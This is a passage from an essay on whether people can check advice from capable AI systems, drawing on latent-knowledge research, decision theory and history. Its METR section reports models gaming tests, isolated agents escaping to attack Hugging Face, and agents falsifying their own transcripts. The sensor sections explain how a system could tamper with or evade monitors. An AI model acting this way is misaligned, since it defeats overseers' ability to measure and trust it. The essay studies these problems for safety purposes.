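- **Text properties:** a language model edits a passage according to a list of rules. The measurements look for signs that one particular rule applied, but other rules can leave similar signs.
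- **Function correctness:** the measurements are the results of tests on a short program. For example, a function that should add two numbers but just doubles the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

Each set has a *trusted* part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an *untrusted* part, where they sometimes all indicate success even though the outcome didn't occur. The detectors could learn from both parts, but without the true answers for the untrusted one. Roger and colleagues then gave each detector pairs of one real and one fake success and counted how often it ranked the real one higher. Random guessing would rank it higher half the time.

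One of the better methods used failed tampering to train a detector. If a thief hacks only one of two cameras, the recordings contradict each other. Examples with contradictory measurements can teach the detector what tampering looks like inside the model, and it may then recognise tampering that fooled every measurement.

On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple alternatives, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers. The method based on contradictions did best on the stories, though far from perfectly, and also helped with the text passages. On function correctness, which Roger and colleagues considered closest to a problem developers would soon face, no method beat the simplest ones. They were unsure whether the methods or the examples caused this result, since a program that passes some tests and fails others may simply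 be wrong.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were small even for their time, and the examples were fixed, so no system was trying to evade the detectors. Later research includes EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project noting that the most common approach is still some form of asking the model what it thinks. Other researchers have tried to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity, or have proposed systems that are honest by design.

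### The 2026 impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the argument about the two reporters. It uses *causal influence diagrams*, which show facts about the world, a system's decisions and its reward as points joined by arrows. Arrows into a decision show what information the system has when it decides, and arrows into the reward show what the reward depends on.

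Their main example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. One question is whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. Sunshine affects the temperature, so there is an arrow from sunshine to the temperature reading, and the system can make an informed guess. But there can be no arrow from sunshine to the reward, because the developers cannot reward an answer for matching a fact they never observed. In the minister's case, the strength of the ground deep beneath the dam plays the same role as the sunshine.

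Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the one the system considers most probable. They call a system *robustly capable* if it gets the best achievable reward under every change in its environment. They prove one theorem for an evaluator who makes mistakes during training and another for one who does not.

If the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern that the system can learn, copying them earns more reward than honesty does. Every robustly capable system therefore becomes an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer the evaluator would believe. An evaluation simulator is like a human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be human.

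The other theorem assumes that the evaluator is right about every example in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. A system that says what is most probably true and a system that says what the evaluator would believe then earn the same reward throughout training, and give different answers only later. If the training method does not favor one robustly capable system over another, it may produce either. So no such method can guarantee honesty, even with perfect feedback.

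This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The word "may" specifies no probability, so the theorem would hold whether training produced an evaluation simulator once in a million attempts or nearly every time. Real training methods also tend to favour some solutions over others that score equally well, although nobody knows whether that makes honesty more likely here. Developers could also look inside the system instead of judging only its answers, and Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest using such methods to provide feedback.

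The theorem also requires a situation in which the evaluator is wrong. If the minister could reliably find out the truth in every case she might ask about, the two kinds of system would always give the same answers. She won't be able to do that, but each new anchor removes some of the cases in which an evaluation simulator could mislead her.

However, some of the paper's assumptions may be too generous. It assumes that people and the system divide the world into the same facts, so that a question about "the diamond" has a clear meaning inside the system. Christiano and colleagues thought this assumption might fail, and they regarded that possibility as a central part of the problem.

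### Systems that interfere with their own tests

Current AI systems already interfere with attempts to measure them. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used software tasks to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests or using methods the instructions ruled out, and it did so more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup.

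METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted those attempts as failures, over 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it left them out. The last estimate had a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

METR could still reach a judgement from other evidence. The long-term trend and other test results suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. But those test results came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR did not change its conclusions because of that review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

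METR at least noticed the cheating, and was somewhat reassured by how obvious it was. It might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. A clean record would look the same whether a model behaved better or hid its misbehavior better, which is a practical case of the problem of the two reporters.

A more serious case followed in July, during a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automated scorer worked, and less at stealing answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete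 as intended, so they could pass only by fooling the scorer.

Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false entries, all of them small. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary that the team saw no agent succeed in changing the original source of the transcripts, and that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

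The incident is strong evidence that systems will sometimes try very hard to influence a measurement when their success depends on it. It is much weaker evidence that they can corrupt every record, since investigators could still reconstruct most of what happened from messages and transcripts. But the investigators might not have noticed a perfect forgery, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable.

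### Reaching every channel

The main reply to this view is that the advisor has to corrupt every gauge, and one failure can expose the rest. If the gauges disagree, the minister can see that something is wrong without knowing which one is right. Suppose the advisor has a 90% chance of corrupting any one gauge without leaving a trace, independently of the others. Its chance of doing this to all of them is about 35% with ten gauges and about 4% with thirty.

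The reply is weaker against a more capable advisor. By the same arithmetic, if the advisor's chance of corrupting each gauge rises to 99.9%, its chance of corrupting all thirty is 97%. That chance is even higher if one password opens them all. Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. They think sensors may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and that it is dangerous to keep adding more to stop a system that is searching for ways around them.

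A *hold-out sensor* is meant to avoid this race. The owner of the vault installs a second camera on a separate circuit and keeps it out of everything the system learns from. The system chooses its plans by how they will look on the first camera, so even if it is able to fool the second, it gains nothing by doing so, and one of the two conditions for an incentive to tamper is missing. If the first camera shows a diamond and the second shows an empty pedestal, the owner has detected the deception.

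Critics reply that a capable system may notice the second camera, or work out from the owner's past behaviour where she would probably put one. It doesn't have to be certain that the camera exists, because it can choose plans that would also fool any camera she is likely to have installed. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on what its training rewarded. It would have a reason if it learned to satisfy the owner, whatever she might look at, but not if it learned only to make one camera's footage look good.

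Defenders of the idea answer that the owner controls the training data, so she can train the system only on records from before the camera was installed and leave out anything about her own habits. This would probably work against a system with narrow knowledge. It is less convincing for one that has learned a great deal about the world, because it will know that cameras and microphones exist and that worried owners hide them.

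A stronger objection is that some tampering might be invisible to any sensor. In an extreme version, tiny machines replace everything in the room with replicas that respond correctly to every test. Some researchers doubt that such tampering is possible, since a false picture of the world ought to lead to a wrong prediction somewhere. Others reply that the experiment needed to expose it might be too complicated for the owner to understand. If she asked another AI system to design the experiment, she would have to trust that system as well.

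ARC was looking for a method that works in the worst case, and hidden sensors don't provide one. The minister needs less, since anything that substantially lowers *f* is useful to her. To corrupt a gauge, the advisor needs access to it as well as intelligence. If someone reads a water level by hand in a borehole that the advisor knows nothing about, the advisor can change the result only by acting on the ground or on the person. Signing the data at the sensor would protect the reading in transit but not the ground around the gauge, which people have also been known to tamper with.

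Her advisor has more access than most, because it schedules repairs and could send a crew to dig drains. It would also learn about a new gauge if the purchase order or maintenance visits went through its systems. So she would have to pay for the gauge from another budget and have someone outside the dam's staff install and read it.

She also has to be careful how she uses the result, because asking the advisor why the hidden gauge disagrees with the others would reveal the gauge. The same thing can happen more slowly in training. If developers keep adjusting a system until the hidden sensor stops showing problems, they may select a system that fools that sensor too.

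## The view that the largest decisions have nothing to check against

Suppose the minister has a gauge that the advisor knows nothing about, she trusts the person who reads it, and its readings match the other gauges' in showing that the dam is sound today. She still has to decide whether to move the town out of the valley, which would take most of her budget for ten years and scatter lifelong neighbours. She can't use any gauge to find out whether the dam will fail in 2040 or outlast everyone involved.

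On this view, many grave decisions are like the decision about the town. The main danger is missing evidence, so an advisor can mislead the minister without forging anything, by making a confident forecast that nobody can test before she acts. If she would hear the same forecast whether it was right or wrong, *t* and *f* in the odds formula are equal, and the forecast should not change her beliefs.

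### Where the view comes from

One version of this view comes from two psychologists who expected to disagree. Gary Klein admired the quick decisions of fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how badly experts can judge. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses who care for newborns can meet both, because infections have early signs and the nurses soon learn whether they were right.

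Experts who make long-term political forecasts don't meet the conditions for skilled intuition. Kahneman and Klein cite research by Philip Tetlock, in which highly educated specialists made such forecasts no more accurately than untrained newspaper readers. They think the specialists did poorly because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast. They also describe the feedback on long-term judgements as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", which lets a specialist stay confident without being skilled.

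A more capable advisor might do better. Kahneman and Klein accept that statistical rules outperform people when the clues are weak, although the rules' accuracy is still limited. Some people in forecasting tournaments have since shown skill over periods of months. But the minister would have to wait thirty years to confirm that an AI system was good at thirty-year forecasts.

Prompt feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician famous for spotting typhoid before symptoms appeared. He felt each patient's tongue, predicted typhoid, and was always right, because his hands were spreading the disease. The same paper describes a manager who hires only people with high test scores and gives them excellent mentors. They do well, so the test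 looks accurate, but the manager never finds out how the rejected candidates would have done.

People seem bad at noticing this problem. *Unable to Tell Kind from Wicked Environments* (2018) reports four experiments in which people were not sensitive to whether feedback was worth having.

In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who studied urban planning, argued that public policy problems have no definite end point. A chess problem ends at checkmate, but planners trying to reduce poverty stop when they run out of money, time or patience. People can judge the result as better or worse but not as true or false, and those it affects may disagree. Planners also can't experiment freely, because a motorway changes a city even if they later regret building it.

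The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni, also writing in 1973, studied goods whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them, unless they pay for more information. A patient may recover just as well after losing a healthy appendix as after losing a diseased one. Since the patient can't tell the difference, the surgeon can sell unnecessary operations. Advice about preventing a disaster has the same weakness, because the customer sees no disaster whether or not the advice was necessary.

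Several of these arguments rest on what statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. We can observe what followed from the option a leader chose, but not what would have happened in the same case if the leader had chosen differently. Medical researchers get around this by giving a drug to some patients and not to others, then comparing the groups' averages, but a country can't run that experiment on itself.

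### Five tests for a decision

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any decision:

1. **Can anyone observe the key fact before acting?** If so, a measurement or an inspection may settle the matter, and the advisor's record matters less.
2. **Does an outcome appear in time?** It should come early enough to correct the decision, or at least to warn the decision-maker against trusting the same advisor again.
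3. **Does the case repeat?** One good result may be luck, but a hundred similar cases can separate luck from skill.
4. **Can anyone observe the alternative?** Without a comparison, a good result doesn't show that the decision caused it.
5. **Do people agree on what counts as success?** If they don't, the same outcome can count as proof for one side and as failure for the other.

A long record can prove little when no one can see what would have happened otherwise, as military deterrence shows. Suppose a country faces a 2% chance of attack each year without a certain weapon and a 1% chance with it (the numbers are invented). Forty years of peace would be about 45% likely if the weapon did nothing and 67% likely if it halved the risk. The ratio is only 1.5, which is weaker evidence than one reading from a decent gauge, so someone who started at even odds should end up 60% confident that the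 weapon works.

The table applies the tests to ten decisions. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time. The entries are rough judgements, and the details of a case could change them.

| Decision | Key fact visible first? | Outcome in time? | Repeats? | Alternative visible? | Success agreed? | Evidence that helps | What stays unanchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
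| Approving a medicine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Randomised trials | Rare or very late side effects |
| Changing an interest rate | Partly | After a year or more | Yes | No | Mostly | Price and employment data, scored forecasts | What another rate would have done |
| Closing borders in an epidemic | Partly | Within weeks | Rarely | Partly, in other countries | No | Random tests of travellers, sewage samples | Infections avoided, and how to weigh them against lost income |
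| Making a large merger | Partly | After years | Rarely for one firm | No | Mostly | Audited accounts, checks by people who oppose the deal | Whether the firms would have done better apart |
| Moving the town below the dam | Partly | Perhaps never | No | Partly, since the dam remains | No | Independent gauges, ground surveys | Whether the dam will fail decades from now |
| Releasing a frontier AI model | Partly | Often | Yes, but each model differs | No | No | Outside tests, limited release, incident records | Rare misuse, and behaviour that no test triggers |
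| Pausing a frontier AI model | Partly | Rarely | Rarely | No | No | Test results, outside audits of the pause | Harm avoided, and what rivals do meanwhile |
| Choosing a deterrence posture | Weapons yes, intentions no | Only if it fails | No | No | Mostly | Satellite counts, inspections | Whether the enemy would have attacked anyway |
| Retaliating on a missile warning | Partly, within minutes | Too late | False alarms do | No | No | Sensors that work in different ways | The purpose of the launch, and what retaliation would achieve |
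| Starting a war | Partly | After years | Rarely | No | No | Photographs, inspections on the ground | Resistance, occupation, and what peace would have brought |

Only the medicine comes close to passing every test, but evidence can still settle part of a decision that fails most of them. On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence command displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no missiles. That check could show whether an attack was under way, but not whether retaliating against a real one would make anyone safer.

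A bad release of an AI model may cause incidents that people can count, but the incidents that a good pause prevents leave no record, while the pause's costs appear in the company's accounts. An advisor who recommended the pause may therefore look wrong even if it prevented a disaster.

### Cuba, October 1962

On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed western Cuba. Analysts in Washington studied the film the next day and saw long, canvas-covered objects near San Cristóbal. They compared the objects' length with that of missiles the Soviet army had paraded in Moscow. They also had technical manuals from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who was spying for Britain and the United States. The objects matched a nuclear-capable missile that could reach Washington.

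President Kennedy saw the photographs on 16 October and asked how the analysts knew what they were looking at. They told him they could tell from the length of the missiles. His brother Robert later wrote that he could see only what looked like a cleared field or the basement of a house, so the president's circle had to trust the interpreters. But others could check the claim. Navy jets flew low over the sites on 23 October and took much closer pictures. The photographs also contradicted the Soviet foreign minister, who had assured Kennedy on 18 October that Soviet aid to Cuba was purely defensive.

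A genuine photograph alone would not have been enough. In April 1961, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, had shown a picture of a bomber with Cuban markings to support the claim that Cuban pilots had turned against Fidel Castro. The picture accurately showed the plane, but the CIA had painted the markings on it without Stevenson's knowledge.

The missile crisis also fits the research that Kahneman and Klein reviewed, which listed photo interpreters among the professions with real expertise and intelligence analysts among those that performed poorly. In September 1962, American intelligence had formally judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put such missiles in Cuba, partly because it had never taken that kind of risk abroad. One failure proves little about a profession, but the interpreters were comparing an object with known examples, while the analysts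 were predicting a choice by a foreign leader who had reason to hide it.

Kennedy had much less evidence to guide his next decision. His military chiefs wanted to bomb the missile sites, but the general who would have run the attack could not promise to destroy them all. No photograph could show how the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would respond. The Americans also did not know that more than 40,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, several times their estimate, or that those troops had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which kept the option of bombing open.

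Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles from Cuba. American aircraft could then photograph them on the decks of departing ships, so part of the outcome was visible within weeks. Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. Nobody can score that estimate, because the crisis happened once and ended peacefully. The peaceful ending also doesn't show whether air strikes would have started a nuclear war.

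### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

Before the invasion of Iraq, the American and British governments claimed that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Inspectors could test those claims. They returned to Iraq in November 2002, and in under four months the United Nations commission led by Hans Blix carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated the nuclear claims.

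In February 2003, the American government gave the IAEA documents that appeared to record a uranium deal between Niger and Iraq. American officials had held copies since the previous October. One letter carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years before its date. The agency's staff found such mistakes with the help of ordinary internet searches. On 7 March, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

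Exposing the forgery did not disprove every claim about uranium. The British government said it had other intelligence that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, and an official British review later defended that statement. ElBaradei also reported that some aluminium tubes, which American officials had linked to a nuclear programme, were probably for rockets.

Blix had a harder task because no single observation could prove that Iraq had no chemical weapons, just as none could prove that the dam was safe. Iraq could not fully account for its old stocks, and the inspectors could not search the whole country. An empty building was weaker evidence to an official who thought Iraq was good at hiding things.

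The odds formula shows how far officials could differ while reasoning correctly from the same reports. Suppose one official starts out 90% sure that Iraq has weapons, and thinks the searches would find nothing 30% of the time if it did and 95% of the time if it didn't (again, the numbers are invented). After the inspectors find nothing, the official should be about 74% sure. A colleague who was equally sure at the start, but thinks Iraq could hide its weapons from 90% of such searches, would stay at almost 90%.

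The inspectors could test the assumption behind this disagreement. Intelligence services gave them a list of places to look, and Blix later said they found something at only three of those sites, none of it connected with weapons of mass destruction. Finding nothing at a site an informant named is evidence against the informant as well as the claim. After the invasion, an American-led survey group spent more than a year searching and found no stockpiles.

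No comparable check was possible for forecasts of what would follow the invasion of Iraq. In February 2003, General Eric Shinseki, the head of the American army, told senators that controlling the country might take several hundred thousand soldiers. Two days later, the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, dismissed such estimates as far too high. Vice President Dick Cheney predicted that Iraqis would greet the Americans as liberators. In January, America's National Intelligence Council had warned that Iraq's deeply divided society might turn to violence.

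Past occupations gave some guidance, but people disagreed about which ones resembled Iraq. Experience in the Balkans suggested that keeping order would take a very large force. Wolfowitz objected that Iraq lacked the Balkans' history of ethnic militias fighting each other. Hogarth and colleagues note that the choice of comparison cases can change the conclusion. No inspector could check in advance which comparison would fit the Iraq of 2006.

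An insurgency began within months of the invasion of Iraq, and civil war later followed. This was strong evidence against the optimistic forecasts, but it came too late to undo the invasion. Some defenders of the war still argue that Saddam would have rearmed once the inspectors left. Nobody can check that claim, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the invasion.

Iraq therefore supports the view only in part. The occupation was dangerous to plan because evidence was missing, but evidence about weapons was arriving before the war. Blix asked for more months to finish the inspections, and the American and British governments invaded anyway.

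### Splitting a decision into parts

Some people think checking advice stays easier than producing it. They reply that nobody has to judge a large decision all at once. An advisor can list the premises behind its recommendation, and other people can test them. If some can't be tested, the decision-maker can try the plan on a small scale or choose steps she can reverse.

The reply works best when a premise turns out to be false, so checking premises is better for stopping a bad plan than for approving a good one. If the case for a war depends on an enemy having certain weapons, good evidence that it has none defeats that case, whatever anyone believes about the occupation that would follow. Confirming that the enemy has the weapons would do much less to settle the decision, because the occupation could still go wrong.

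How much checks help also depends on which premises they cover. Suppose a plan works only if five independent premises are true. Four are each 90% likely and the fifth is 50% likely, so the plan has about a 33% chance of working. If inspectors raise confidence in each of the first four to 99%, the plan's chance rises to 48%. More checking of those four can't raise it above 50%. Yet the advisor can truthfully report that it has verified four of the five premises, which sounds reassuring.

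An advisor that writes the list can therefore mislead even if every entry is true. It can break the easy part into twenty checkable statements and cover the hard part in one vague sentence, or omit it. People do this even without intending to mislead. In a May 2003 interview, Wolfowitz said that the administration chose weapons of mass destruction as its main reason for war because it was the one reason everyone could agree on. That choice directed much of the argument towards weapons and away from the occupation.

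The minister can reduce this problem by asking someone else to write the list, preferably a person who opposes the plan and hasn't seen the advisor's version. Kahneman and Klein recommend a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and each member spends two minutes writing down why. Treating the failure as certain is meant to draw out more criticism. The people writing the list may still miss a danger that only the advisor understands, but at least the advisor didn't choose which dangers to leave out.

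A small trial can show how a large decision would turn out if the small case resembles the large one. A central bank can move interest rates in small steps, and two firms can run a joint project before they merge. But a government cannot learn how a whole country will react to occupation by first occupying a tenth of it.

Trials also provide little evidence about rare harms. Suppose a company gives a new AI model to 10,000 people and none of them does serious damage with it. If the true risk were 3 in 10,000 per person, there would still be about a 5% chance of this result. The company therefore can't confidently rule out that risk, which would mean 30,000 harmful cases among 100 million users. The real number could be higher if malicious users wait for the full release, or if the model behaves better when it detects that it is in a trial.

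Reversible steps often help more, since they remain useful even when every forecast is poor. Kennedy's blockade is the best example, because it gave Khrushchev time to answer and Kennedy could still order an attack if the answer was bad. But while Kennedy waited, Soviet crews made more of the missiles ready to fire.

Some steps look easier to reverse than they are. By March 2003, the United States and Britain had more than 200,000 troops around Iraq. Bringing them home was possible but would have damaged both governments politically, and keeping them there through the summer would have been expensive. The build-up had helped get the inspectors back into Iraq, but then made it harder to give them more time.

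Splitting a decision into parts usually makes it safer, but the minister must find out which parts she still can't check. For the town, she can check the state of the ground, the cost of new houses and whether families would accept an offer to move. She could begin with the streets closest to the dam. None of this settles how much a small chance of a terrible flood in thirty years should count against certain upheaval now.

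### Could strategy become more checkable?

Business strategy is a useful test of the reply, because there are many companies and their results appear sooner than those of wars. In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), an exchange published in *Strategy Science*, seven scholars set out positions, many of them opposed. Felipe Csaszar argues that AI can do strategy if people make strategy "verifiable", because a system needs a clear signal of success to learn from.

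Csaszar proposes three possible checks. Researchers could test systems on predictions with known outcomes, such as how a product launch turned out or how a share price reacted to an announcement. Experts could compare plans written by AI and by people. A set of tests could measure abilities such as reasoning about causes. Csaszar cites a study in which experienced investors rated a language model's business plans higher, on average, than plans entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up programme.

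The three proposals differ in how well they resist a misleading advisor. The advisor can't change the result of a product launch by writing well. An expert's rating, however, measures how good a plan looks before anyone tries it, so a persuasive advisor could score highly with a plan that would fail.

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist in the exchange, accepts that AI might learn to predict success in routine decisions such as marketing campaigns, for which companies have plenty of past data. For larger decisions that depend on doing something new, she says it is unclear what a reliable set of correct answers would contain. Her objection is close to the concerns behind the third and fourth tests, that the case doesn't repeat and that nobody sees how the rejected strategy would have done.

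Teppo Felin, another participant, goes further and says AI can't do strategy at all, because it recombines patterns from the past. He imagines a language model trained on everything written by 1633, which would have classified Galileo's theory as wrong. Some recent mathematical results from AI are evidence against such a broad claim about novelty. But mathematics has proof checkers, so success there doesn't answer Hullman's objection.

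Felin's evidence about investors supports a narrower worry, that making decisions easier to score can change which ones people make. He cites a study in which venture capitalists who adopted data tools became more likely to back companies that resembled past successes and less likely to back the unusual ones that became rare, huge winners.

Karim Lakhani thinks it is fair to compare AI systems with human experts, who also make many mistakes. He cites a study in which experienced dentists missed about half of the dental problems they were looking for. Researchers could calculate that figure because they had a reference standard for the X-rays. No such standard exists for decisions to go to war, so nobody can say whether a general or an AI system makes fewer errors in them. As a remedy, Lakhani proposes tournaments in which people, AI systems and mixed teams solve the same strategic problems.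 These would help with repeatable problems, if the designers can include the features that matter.

Mari Sako argues that a strategist, unlike an exam candidate, has to decide what the problem is before any answer can be scored. A system could answer "How can we make this dam safer?" perfectly when the better question was whether anyone should live below it. This is also why it matters so much who splits a decision into premises.

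Csaszar would use AI where results are verifiable and feedback is quick, and keep human oversight where the stakes are high and feedback is weak. That is sensible, but it doesn't give the overseers the evidence that weak feedback fails to provide. By Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, their intuition is also least reliable there. People can still contribute by deciding which risks and losses they are willing to accept, and by being accountable for the result.

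James Evans suggests having AI systems with opposing biases argue in front of the decision-maker. In experiments by his group, people who received a single credible recommendation from an AI system felt confident but were poor at separating true from false information. They did better when they saw opposing systems argue. Those experiments used claims that researchers could mark as true or false, so they can't show that the method improves judgements about a war or a town's future. The method might still help the minister find an untested premise that would be easy to miss in a single polished answer.

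People can disagree in this way without anyone lying or being uninformed. In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) builds a mathematical model in which people with the same information can still reach different conclusions, because some decisions are too unusual for statistics to settle. Gans assumes that AI is strong where data are plentiful and less credible where a decision depends on judgement. In the model, formal authority adds most where people disagree and advice alone fails to persuade them. Gans proposes giving AI systems more control as they demonstrate their effectiveness. Demonstrating effectiveness on a decision like moving the town might take thirty years, and a good record on pump repairs would be a poor substitute.

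## Whether the chance of being checked keeps an advisor truthful

A tax office can discourage cheating by auditing only a few returns, because nobody knows whose it will pick. People who think checking work will stay easier than producing it hope that random checks will also deter advisors from lying. The minister can't examine every report about her dam, but if she might examine any of them, the advisor has a reason to be truthful in all of them. People who expect a capable system to tamper with the instruments are doubtful, because an audit doesn't deter someone who can fake its result. Economists have modelled both random audits and audits whose results can be faked.

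### What an advisor will say when nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much an expert will reveal when the listener can't check the expert's claims, lying carries no penalty, and the two want somewhat different things. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the dam's repairs could need anything from nothing to $100 million, with every amount equally likely, and only the advisor knows the figure. The minister wants to spend exactly what is needed, while the advisor wants her to spend $10 million more. If she believed whatever figure the advisor gave, it would add $10 million to the true one. Knowing this, she would subtract $10 million, so it would add $20 million, and so on. She therefore can't trust any exact figure it gives.

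The advisor can still be honest if its message is vaguer. Suppose it says only "under $30 million" or "over $30 million", and the minister spends the middle of that range, $15 million or $65 million. If the repairs need exactly $30 million, the advisor wants $40 million, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference. If they need less, it prefers $15 million, and if they need more, it prefers $65 million, so it never gains by lying. The minister's typical error falls from about $29 million without advice to about $18 million.

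In this version of the model, as Jain and Roy (2026) set out in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, the advisor's words convey nothing if what the two sides want differs by more than a quarter of the full range. Two messages are possible below a quarter, three below a twelfth and four below a twenty-fourth. The minister may learn nothing even when her interests are close to the advisor's, because if she ignores every message, the advisor has no reason to make its messages informative. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem is correct.

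In the model, the minister knows how far the advisor's aims differ from hers. She probably wouldn't know this if the advisor were an AI system. And if the advisor wants her to spend as much as possible, whatever the dam needs, she can't learn anything from cheap talk.

### When silence counts as bad news

The minister can learn far more if the advisor can withhold evidence but not forge it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed this case in 1981. Suppose an inspector has graded the dam from 1 (worst) to 5, with each grade equally likely. The advisor holds the signed certificate and wants her to think as highly of the dam as possible.

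1. If the advisor stayed silent whatever the grade, she would assume the average, 3. An advisor with a 4 or a 5 does better by showing it.
2. Silence now means a 1, 2 or 3, so she assumes 2, and an advisor with a 3 shows it.
3. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, so she assumes 1.5, and an advisor with a 2 shows it.
4. Only an advisor with a 1 has nothing to gain by speaking, so she treats silence as a 1.

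Economists call this process *unravelling*. The minister learns every grade without inspecting anything herself, provided she is sure that the advisor has a certificate and that it is genuine.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails if the advisor may have no evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody has inspected the dam, and an advisor without a certificate can't prove that it has none. Among 100 such dams, 50 are uninspected, with an average grade of 3, and another 20 have a certificate with a 1 or a 2. The average grade of these 70 dams is about 2.6. If the advisor is silent about all of them, it does better by hiding a 2 than by showing it, and the minister greatly overestimates the worst dams.

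If only 10% of dams lacked an inspection, the minister would infer a grade of about 1.7 from silence, and only advisors with a 1 would hide it. She can therefore learn more from an advisor by making sure that evidence exists. If she ordered the inspection and knows its date, the advisor can no longer credibly say "we have no results". She also has to be suspicious enough of silence. In laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), people thought too well of senders who disclosed nothing.

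### When lying has a cost

Most advisors can lie but have some reason not to. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) extends Sobel and Crawford's model by adding a cost that rises with the size of the lie. This cost might come from the risk of a penalty after a random audit, the work of falsifying accounts, or a dislike of lying.

Almost every advisor in this model exaggerates, and the listener knows it. Suppose advisors habitually add a point to a dam's safety score out of ten. The minister reads a 7 as a 6. An advisor who honestly reported a 6 would make her think the dam was a 5, so it exaggerates too. But the scale stops at ten, so dams that deserve a 9 and dams that deserve a 10 both get a 10. Kartik finds that some dams of different quality share the top score however much an advisor loses by lying, although fewer do as that loss grows. The minister can therefore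 distinguish between bad dams better than between dams the advisor calls excellent, which is a problem because "the dam is safe" is a claim near the top of the scale.

The cost of lying also affects whether the decision-maker should let the advisor decide. Wouter Dessein had earlier found that, with cheap talk, she does better to hand over the decision unless their interests differ a lot. In Kartik's main example, once lying is costly enough, she can do better by keeping the decision and listening to the advisor, however much their interests differ.

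### Tests that an advisor can fake

The minister could demand a test result instead of a statement. In *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, Qiu and Shan (2025) call information "semi-hard" if someone can fabricate it at a cost. Suppose a safe dam scores at least 60 on a strength test, and faking up to 15 points is worth the expense to the owner. A pass mark of 60 would let through dams that really score 45. A pass mark of 75 keeps out every unsafe dam, but the owner of a dam that really scores 65 has to fake ten points to get it approved.

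Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta (2022) found that the best test for a decision-maker sets the passing mark above the real standard and relies on good candidates to falsify their results to pass. It also approves some substandard candidates at random, so that they gain less from faking.

The best pass mark changes if owners respond by actually improving their dams. A mark of 60 then leads the owners of dams scoring 45 or more to strengthen them to 60, so the minister has no reason to set it higher. Before choosing a mark, the minister has to judge whether owners will reinforce their dams or falsify the readings.

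The order of tests matters too. A bank can buy assets that are easy to sell just before a test of its cash reserves, then sell them before a test of its borrowing. Running both tests together prevents this. Yet Qiu and Shan find that when candidates can only fake their results, strict tests in a fixed order work better, because strict tests already keep out bad candidates and a harder procedure would exclude more good ones.

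Testing more often can also defeat its own purpose. In the model that Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, present, someone such as a regulator keeps an applicant on probation until a test settles whether it is good or bad. A bad applicant can imitate a good one, but only at a continuing cost. If tests are infrequent, imitation isn't worth the cost, so the bad applicant behaves as usual and eventually fails. If they are too frequent, it imitates the good one all the time and the tests reveal nothing. When the regulator looks equally hard for passes and failures, this limits the rate of conclusive results:

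highest useful testing rate = *c* / (*H* − *F*)

Here *c* is the monthly cost of imitation, and *H* and *F* are what approval and rejection are worth to the applicant. If imitation costs $1 million a month and approval is worth $20 million more than rejection, the regulator can get a conclusive result once every 20 months on average. If approval is worth $200 million more, the wait is 200 months, or nearly 17 years, so the approvals worth most to applicants take the longest to test properly.

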